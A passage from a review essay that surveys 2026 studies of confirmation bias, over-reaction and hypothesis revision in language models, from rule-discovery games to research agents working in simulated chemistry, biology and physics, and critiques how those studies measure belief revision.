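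The measure of confirmation bias was the number of tested triples that contradicted the model's stated guess, divided by the number that fit it. A second model turned each guess into a short program, which was run on the triple to check whether it fit. A ratio of 1 means that half of the tests contradicted the guess. With the ordinary instructions, every model's ratio was below 1, ranging from 0.14 for Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on to 0.72 for Qwen3-14B with reasoning switched off.

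Among models of the same type, those with higher ratios tended to solve more games. Switching reasoning on in the Qwen3 models, however, raised success while lowering the ratio. The table separates the games a model solved with its first guess, before any test, from those it solved later. (The counts follow from the published rates for 80 games per model.)

| Model | Reasoning | Tests that contradict the guess | Solved by first guess | Solved later, out of the rest |
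|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | no | 20% | 9 | 0 of 71 |
| Qwen3-14B | no | 42% | 14 | 4 of 66 |
| Qwen3-14B | yes | 16% | 10 | 17 of 70 |
| Qwen3-32B | no | 33% | 18 | 8 of 62 |
| Qwen3-32B | yes | 12% | 12 | 21 of 68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 40% | 7 | 51 of 73 |

Without reasoning, Qwen3-14B used triples that did not fit its own guess in 42 per cent of its tests, but learned almost nothing from them. With reasoning, it ran far fewer such tests and solved four times as many of the remaining games. This suggests that a lack of contrary evidence was a smaller obstacle than failing to use the answers or failing to think of the right rule, though the published figures don't show which of these two failures occurred. Some of the triples may also have been slips, such as a 4 included in what was meant to be three primes.

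Jhaveri and colleagues say they study how models select evidence, not how models interpret it. They also found that when Qwen3-8B stated its guess again from the same point in the game, the new guess matched the original only 82 per cent of the time. If a model's guess changes on the next turn, that is therefore only weak evidence that the last answer caused the change.

A further experiment suggests that models run few contrary tests partly because they consider few alternatives. The prompt listed 12 candidate rules and stated that all were equally likely. The model had four tests and five guesses. Qwen3-32B's ratio rose from 0.14 to 1.00 without an instruction to look for counterexamples. It solved 77 per cent of these games, whereas a player that named five different rules at random would solve 42 per cent. Adding an instruction to think in opposites raised the ratio to 2.05, but success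 rose only to 79 per cent. For Qwen3-14B, the ratio more than doubled and success did not change.

### Prompts, fine-tuning and the Blicket test

Jhaveri and colleagues tried two instructions that had helped people in the 2-4-6 task. "Think in opposites" asks the player to pick one feature of the last example and try a triple with the opposite feature. "Dual goal" calls triples that fit the rule DAX and all others MED, and asks for both rules. Klayman and Ha had discussed an earlier version of the dual-goal instruction with human players, who ran even fewer tests that they expected to fall outside the DAX rule. The players treated MED as a separate hypothesis and tried triples that fitted it, which had the same effect as testing triples outside the DAX rule.

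| Models | Ordinary instructions | Think in opposites | Dual goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with reasoning | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five without reasoning | 19% | 25% | 13% |

The gain from thinking in opposites therefore depends on whether the model reasons before it answers. It does not always come from more contrary tests. The method raised the success rate of QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, from 50 to 59 per cent, while the model's ratio of contrary tests rose only from 0.36 to 0.37.

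Jhaveri and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 models on tests that a model had proposed when prompted to think in opposites, so that the change would last without the prompt. On rules not used in training, Qwen3-32B's score rose from 41 to 64 per cent after training on its own tests. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 21 to 35 per cent after training on its own tests, a gain that could be chance (p = 0.053), and to 59 per cent after training on the larger model's tests.

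They then tested the fine-tuned models on the Blicket test, which developmental psychologists designed for children. Some of the objects in a room are "blickets", and a machine turns on when the right combination of them is on top of it. The player must work out which objects are blickets and whether the machine needs at least one of them, exactly one or all. Fine-tuning on number triples raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 57 to 77 per cent. The three versions of Qwen3-8B gained between 2 and 6 points, but none of these gains was statistically significant, so the evidence for transfer comes from one model.

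In another test, the model was told when its answer to a mathematics problem was wrong and could try again up to five times. This is closer to a test of revision, because the model receives the contrary evidence whether or not it looks for it. The version of Qwen3-8B that had trained on its own tests eventually solved 60 per cent of the problems from a 2025 competition, compared with 33 per cent for the original. Qwen3-32B improved by much less, and its gain could be due to chance.

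### Building on the first equation

In *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents*, Knežević, Neshaei and colleagues (2026) asked seven older models to find a hidden equation with three to five variables, such as A + B/C. Each model set the variables, observed the result, and proposed equations as it went. Without worked examples, GPT-4o scored highest, at 16 per cent.

Models tended to commit early to an equation and then adjust it, by changing a number or adding a term, instead of starting again. Qwen2.5-32B repeated an earlier hypothesis in 44 per cent of the runs where it stated more than one. Knežević and colleagues suggest that this may be confirmation bias. The figure comes from a small sample, about 16 runs judging by its margin of error, and it includes any repetitions of equations that still fit the new data, which would not be mistakes. Adjusting an equation that nearly fits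 is also often sensible.

Two variations of the experiment better distinguish the failures. The models were poor at seeking evidence. Without worked examples, they changed one variable at a time in only 22 per cent of their experiments, so they often could not tell which variable had caused a change. But in a version without a separate step for hypotheses, the experimenters ran well-designed experiments for the models. The share of equations solved stayed at 15 per cent for Llama-3.3-70B, fell from 22 to 17 per cent for GPT-4o, and rose from 5 to 10 per cent for Qwen2.5-32B.

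In the other variation, a checker told the model whether each hypothesis was correct. Without worked examples, this raised success by at most 3.4 percentage points. So neither better evidence nor an explicit refutation was enough for most of these models, and their main difficulty seems to have been finding an equation that fit the data.

### Are the first guesses the simplest ones?

In Wason's task, players' first guesses were usually longer than the true rule. For example, "even numbers increasing by two" takes more words than "increasing numbers". In the body-part game, GPT-5.2-Chat began with a long guess, "specialized sensory organs/receptors that detect environmental stimuli". These guesses are evidence against the idea that a simplicity-weighted prior kept players attached to their first guesses, because such a prior would favor short ones.

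A better explanation is that narrow rules fit the starting example more closely. If the experimenter had picked 2, 4, 6 at random from all the triples of whole numbers from 1 to 100 that fit the rule, the example would be 10.7 bits of evidence for "goes up by two" over "increasing numbers", because only 96 triples fit the first rule and 161,700 fit the second. This is the usual penalty for a permissive hypothesis, and a prior would have to favour "increasing numbers" by more than 10.7 bits to outweigh it. In these games, the experimenters deliberately chose examples that also fit a narrower rule, so a player who assumes the example was picked at random is reasoning correctly from a false belief.

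The games also provide little evidence about whether models keep rules that are too broad, because their designers mostly arranged for the first guess to be too narrow. When GPT-5.2-Chat did reach a rule that was too broad, "physical objects", it dropped the rule as soon as it received feedback that the answer was wrong.

None of these studies varied a rule's simplicity independently of its familiarity and then measured revision. "Animal", for example, is both a shorter and a more common description than "aquatic vertebrate". Wason suspected that some of his students were used to number puzzles with a single right continuation, which would favour "increasing by two" for reasons unrelated to its length. Knežević and colleagues came closest, using meaningless variable names and varying the number of variables, with a separate set of equations from real scientific laws. As the number of variables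 rose from three to five, Qwen2.5-32B's success rate with three worked examples fell from 34.5 to 12.1 per cent. This shows that complex equations are harder to find, but it doesn't show whether simple ones are harder to give up.

The missing experiment could use Sun and Saparov's invented creatures, such as the dalpist, because a model cannot have encountered them before. An experimenter could teach models short and long rules about these creatures, varying how often each rule appears independently of its length. Every model would then see the same counterexample, so the result would not depend on which tests each model ran.

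## Records of research agents that meet contrary results

Research agents are language models that run in a loop and use tools such as simulators or laboratory instruments. Their tasks are longer and messier than discovery games, which have one hidden rule and last a few dozen turns. The agents must decide for themselves which hypotheses to consider and which results bear on them. Several studies have searched these agents' logs for signs that contrary results change their conclusions.

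### Looking for revision in agents' logs

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight scientific domains. Some tasks mainly involve following a procedure, such as simulating a molten material. Others require the agent to form and test hypotheses, for example to identify the metal ions in a solution or work out a molecule's structure from its spectra.

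Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the three models in the experiment, turned 626 of the logs into diagrams of the reasoning. It labelled steps as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements or commitments, and linked steps that the text connected. A search for fixed patterns in these diagrams found unused evidence in 68 per cent of the logs. A refuting result led to a new hypothesis in 26 per cent, and no hypothesis changed in 71 per cent.

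| Pattern found in the log | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some evidence never used | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Hypothesis revised after a refutation | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| No hypothesis ever revised | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| A contradiction left unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |

In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed that an unknown molecule was an isopropyl ester and simulated its spectrum. One signal in the simulation came from six hydrogen atoms, but the matching signal in the real spectrum came from only three. The agent wrote that the molecule was therefore not an isopropyl ester. It then decided that simulations can be inaccurate and submitted the isopropyl ester as its answer.

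The percentages are harder to interpret than this example because the 26 per cent is a share of all logs, including those in which no result contradicted a hypothesis. An agent whose first hypothesis was right had nothing to revise, but its log still counts towards the 71 per cent.

A log counts towards the 68 per cent if it has even one unused result, and every tool output counts as evidence, even a list of files. If an agent left a random 5 per cent of its results unused, a log with 20 results would have a 64 per cent chance of containing at least one unused result. This may be why Claude Sonnet 4.5, which performed best and tended to call the most tools, had the highest rates of both unused evidence and revision.

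The coding can also miss evidence that an agent did use. Claude had instructions to rely only on explicit text and to leave out any link it was unsure of, and a missing link makes a result look ignored. In the main published example of ignored evidence, an agent obtains a list of 20 candidate molecules that includes the right one. It then writes that it is looking back at the list and will focus on candidates with a methyl ester group. The diagram has no link from the list to any later step, although the agent did use the list, but badly.

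Three experts checked 25 of the logs and accepted about 96 per cent of the labels and links. They seem to have rated only the links Claude drew, so their check does not show how many links it missed. In one place, the paper's text gives the rate of revision after a refutation as 4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1 per cent for GPT-4o, far below the rates in its table.

Ríos-García and colleagues also tested more directly whether agents stick to mistaken reasoning. They started new runs from partial logs of earlier failures, using tasks that agents otherwise solved 20 to 80 per cent of the time. When an agent inherited all but the last step or two of a failed attempt to identify ions or a molecule, it succeeded at most 12 per cent of the time. They conclude that the earlier errors anchor the agent. In the ion task, however, the new run also repeats the earlier experiments, which use up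 a limited sample, so the agent may have too little left to test a better idea.

### Agents that repair what they cannot diagnose

These diagrams cannot show whether an unused result should have changed the agent's mind. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) investigates this with artificial organisms whose workings the researchers knew completely. Each has 20 genes that affect one another, three external signals and three observable traits. In each organism, one gene is stuck at high or low activity, or one signal is stuck on. The agent can run up to 31 experiments and must name the fault before it tries a treatment.

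On 20 organisms of medium difficulty, Claude Opus 4.6 restored the healthy traits every time but identified the right fault in only 55 per cent of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also restored them every time but identified the right fault in 35 per cent. A treatment can work by changing a gene downstream of the fault, so an agent can cure an organism even if its explanation is wrong.

Seven models each worked on 60 organisms, for a total of 420 sessions. Sessions in which a model ran more experiments than usual were no more likely to end in a correct diagnosis. In 53 of the 60 organisms, the available experiments could in principle single out the fault. Where experiments could rule out at least one plausible wrong fault, the agents saw a result that did so in 91 per cent of sessions, but they reached the correct diagnosis in only 30 per cent of those sessions. One agent suspected the gene G008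 and tested it in three ways. Each result fitted the true fault better, but 14 experiments later the agent still blamed G008.

To locate the failure, Gogleva and colleagues gave all seven models the same evidence with different amounts of help.

| What the model received | Correct answers, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| One decisive result, two candidate faults and what each predicts | 97–100% |
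| A full record of experiments, two candidates and what each predicts | 88–100% |
| The full record and two candidates | 51–74% |
| The full record alone | 37–77% |

When each fault's predictions were available, the models could find the decisive result in a long record and draw the right conclusion from it. In these cases, when a single result contradicted a hypothesis that the experimenters had assigned, the models gave up the hypothesis at least 94 per cent of the time. Accuracy fell sharply when the models had to work out the predictions themselves. The weakest model then did no better than guessing, which would be right about half the time because there were two candidates and almost no answers of "undetermined".

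The models often could not calculate the likelihoods that Bayes' rule requires, although they could use them. A learner with this problem may keep a false hypothesis even if it started with even odds and would have given the evidence its full weight.

The models may not be entirely to blame for this. The experimenters identified decisive results by simulating the true network, which the agents had to infer from a few dozen experiments. This does not show that an ideal reasoner with only the record could have worked out every prediction. In 15 of the 39 organisms where experiments could rule out every wrong fault that fitted the symptoms, no single experiment was enough. An agent could therefore see one decisive result and still reasonably be unsure.

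Agents that had both raised and lowered the true cause identified it in 71 per cent of sessions, compared with 4 per cent for agents that had changed it in only one direction. Comparing the two effects may make the cause easier to recognise, or agents may test a gene more thoroughly once they suspect it.

The models also made the opposite mistake. Each gave up its assigned hypothesis in 5 to 13 of the 43 cases where the result was too close to both predictions to favour either fault.

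### Over-reaction in biochemical search

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that kind of over-reaction throughout a different task in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*. Five models searched seven published datasets for the best combination of ingredients or conditions. In one dataset, the agent chose among 1,728 combinations of base, ligand, solvent, concentration and temperature, testing five in each of ten rounds.

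The researchers estimated each agent's beliefs in two ways. They had a second model read the agent's written reasoning and estimate the probability the agent gave to each option, such as a particular ligand, being part of the best combination. They made the other estimate from how often each option appeared in the next batch of experiments. The two estimates correlated at 0.76, so the agents mostly acted on the beliefs they wrote down.

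One of the study's two statistics is the slope from the martingale test, which is negative when high beliefs tend to fall and low ones tend to rise. The other, excess movement, compares how far beliefs move with how much uncertainty they remove. If $b_i$ is the probability of option i, then for each update

$$\text{movement} = \sum_i (b_i^{\text{new}} - b_i^{\text{old}})^2$$

$$\text{uncertainty} = 1 - \sum_i b_i^2$$

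$$Z = \text{average movement} - \text{average fall in uncertainty}$$

For a Bayesian whose probabilities match the world, the two averages are equal and Z is zero. Suppose two ligands are equally likely to be the better one, and each test is right 80 per cent of the time. After one test, the Bayesian gives the favoured ligand an 80 per cent chance of being better. The next test will, on average, move the Bayesian's beliefs by 0.085 and reduce uncertainty by the same amount.

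An over-reacting learner might jump to 95 per cent after the first test. The second test contradicts the first 32 per cent of the time, and when it does, the learner returns to 50 per cent. On average, its beliefs move by 0.13 at the second step and its uncertainty rises by 0.07, so Z is 0.20.

Errors in reading the beliefs can make a rational agent seem to over-react. If the second model reads a steady belief of 60 per cent as 70 and then as 60 again, the belief seems to have jumped and fallen back. Akke and colleagues therefore corrected both statistics for such errors. When they tested the corrections on a simulated Bayesian agent with noisy readings, the agent seemed to over-react before the correction but not afterwards. Such noise lowers the martingale slope, so it cannot explain the positive slopes that He and colleagues took as evidence of entrenchment.

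After the correction, the models still over-reacted in every round, whether the problem used real chemical names, used generic labels, or was disguised as a choice among things like cars and trees. Removing the chemical knowledge changed what the models could believe at the start but did not stop the over-reaction, which suggests that their chemical priors did not cause it.

However, badly calibrated starting beliefs could produce the same statistics, as with the entrenchment scores. Here the starting beliefs would have to be overconfident, which may partly explain why beliefs moved about three times as far in the first update as in later ones.

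He and colleagues had studied models that reasoned without receiving new data, whereas these agents received a few noisy results every round. Beliefs about single ingredients also leave out combinations, such as a ligand that works well only at high temperature. Another difference is context-stickiness, the study's term for a tendency to choose combinations close to those already listed in the prompt. The agents mentioned exploring in 92 per cent of the reasoning logs, but their choices stayed near earlier ones. When the experimenters removed the list and left only a statistical tool that had learned from the data, the agents explored more widely. They had been following recent data too closely, though someone who saw only their choices might have thought they were clinging to a favourite hypothesis.

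### Worlds where the familiar law is wrong

*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in 22 simulated worlds, where an agent that relies on textbook physics will usually be wrong. In one world, a force periodically changes from attraction to repulsion, and in another, invisible particles pull on the visible ones. The agent releases test particles, observes their motion for up to 16 rounds, and submits an explanation and a program that predicts new motion. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of 11 models, solved half of the worlds when it had five attempts at each.

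To see where agents went wrong, Wiemann and colleagues sorted 50 runs with inaccurate predictions by the stage at which they failed.

| Stage at which the run failed | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Never considered the right kind of law | 3 | 5 |
| Did not extract the relevant signal from the data | 1 | 0 |
| Saw the signal but drew the wrong inference | 10 | 5 |
| Met a contradiction and did not act on it | 8 | 2 |
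| Had the right idea but wrote the wrong program | 8 | 8 |

Only ten of the 50 runs failed mainly because the agent did not act on a contradiction. In another 16, the agent had the right idea but failed because of a fault in its program. Counting only wrong final laws could have made these 16 look like cases of stubbornness.

In the world with invisible particles, Claude Opus 4.7 once measured an acceleration 6.7 times as large as the visible particles could explain. It attributed this to noise and the chaotic effects of close encounters, an auxiliary assumption that let it keep its law. In another world, four of GPT-5.5's attempts to fit a law ended with about the same large error, but the model did not try a different kind of law.

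Giving GPT-5.5 more than four rounds made its predictions more accurate but did not significantly improve its explanations. Wiemann and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to settle on a law early and then adjust the law's parameters. But an agent that could not generate a better law would show the same pattern.

The classification is uncertain because Claude Opus 4.7 sorted the runs, including its own, and had to choose a single cause for each failure. When it sorted the same runs by missing ability, it attributed 15 failures to not considering the right kind of law, compared with 8 when it sorted them by stage.

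### Making agents record their hypotheses

If agents lose track of what their hypotheses predict, writing the hypotheses down in a usable form might help. *EvoSCM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) had agents keep several competing hypotheses as structural causal models, which state what affects what and give an equation for each effect. The agent records what each model predicts, runs an experiment on which the models disagree, and revises the ones that were wrong. It then checks each revised model against all the earlier results, so that fixing one anomaly does not create another.

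This raised GPT-5.5's single-attempt success rate on the DiscoverPhysics worlds from 7 to 56 per cent. Part of the gain may reflect a weak baseline, since Wiemann and colleagues measured 22 per cent for the same model on their full set of worlds. Zhao and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time.

| Version of the system | Average explanation score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 without EvoSCM | 52% |
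| Full system | 75% |
| Hypotheses written as ordinary text | 48% |
| Random experiments | 47% |
| Only one hypothesis at a time | 63% |
| Models rewritten freely, without set revision steps | 71% |

The fixed revision procedure added only about four points. Most of the gain depended on hypotheses that could produce predictions and experiments that could distinguish between them. This fits the results from the artificial organisms, where models revised well once they had each candidate's predictions. It also suggests that unwillingness to revise was not these agents' main obstacle.

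The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, which Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026) describe in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, records beliefs more explicitly but does not calculate them. The agent assigns each hypothesis a probability and can change that probability only by attaching a piece of evidence. It can declare a hypothesis supported at 80 per cent or above and refuted at 20 per cent or below. Agents used the protocol to explain which crystal structures a fixed simulation model favours.

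A comparison agent without the protocol spent 83 per cent of its classified steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. With the protocol, the agent followed new evidence with a belief update 78 per cent of the time. The step definitions almost guarantee a difference, because the tool for attaching evidence also updates the belief, and the comparison agent had no such tool. There were only three runs of each kind, and no known right answer to check the conclusions against.

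Some recorded beliefs did move away from the agents' first guesses. One hypothesis about double perovskites, a family of crystals, rose from 45 to 83 per cent after two tests, and another fell from 50 to 14 per cent. But the agents never overturned a hypothesis that had started above 70 per cent. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest that these high priors may have been justified, or that the agents may not have tested the hypotheses severely enough. If a well-calibrated agent gives 20 hypotheses a probability of 80 per cent each, about four should turn out to be false. The agents also chose their own probabilities and certified their own evidence, so the protocol makes biased updates visible but does not prevent them.

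### What the logs can show about priors

An agent may keep a hypothesis after a contrary result because its starting odds were high or because it revises its beliefs in steps that are too small. Judging from these logs, it may also have failed to work out what the hypothesis predicted, or never have thought of the right alternative. To tell these four explanations apart, a researcher needs to know the agent's starting beliefs, the alternatives it considered and what each predicted. Ordinary logs rarely contain all of this. The artificial organisms come with known predictions but no record of the agents' starting beliefs, while the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol records starting beliefs but has no independent calculation of how strong the evidence was.

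Like the discovery games, these studies did not separate a hypothesis's length from its familiarity. Their closest example of a simplicity-weighted prior comes from a DiscoverPhysics world in which the particles belong to three hidden species with couplings of +1, +3 and −2. All ten runs by Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 ended with a law that gave every particle the same coupling. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.7 had worked out from the data that the particles differed but rejected that conclusion as overfitting.

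Rejecting the more complex law could have been reasonable if stating the extra couplings took more bits than they saved in describing the data. Wiemann and colleagues do not report that comparison. A single coupling is also the more familiar assumption, so even here the log does not show whether the agent preferred it because it was simple or because it was familiar.
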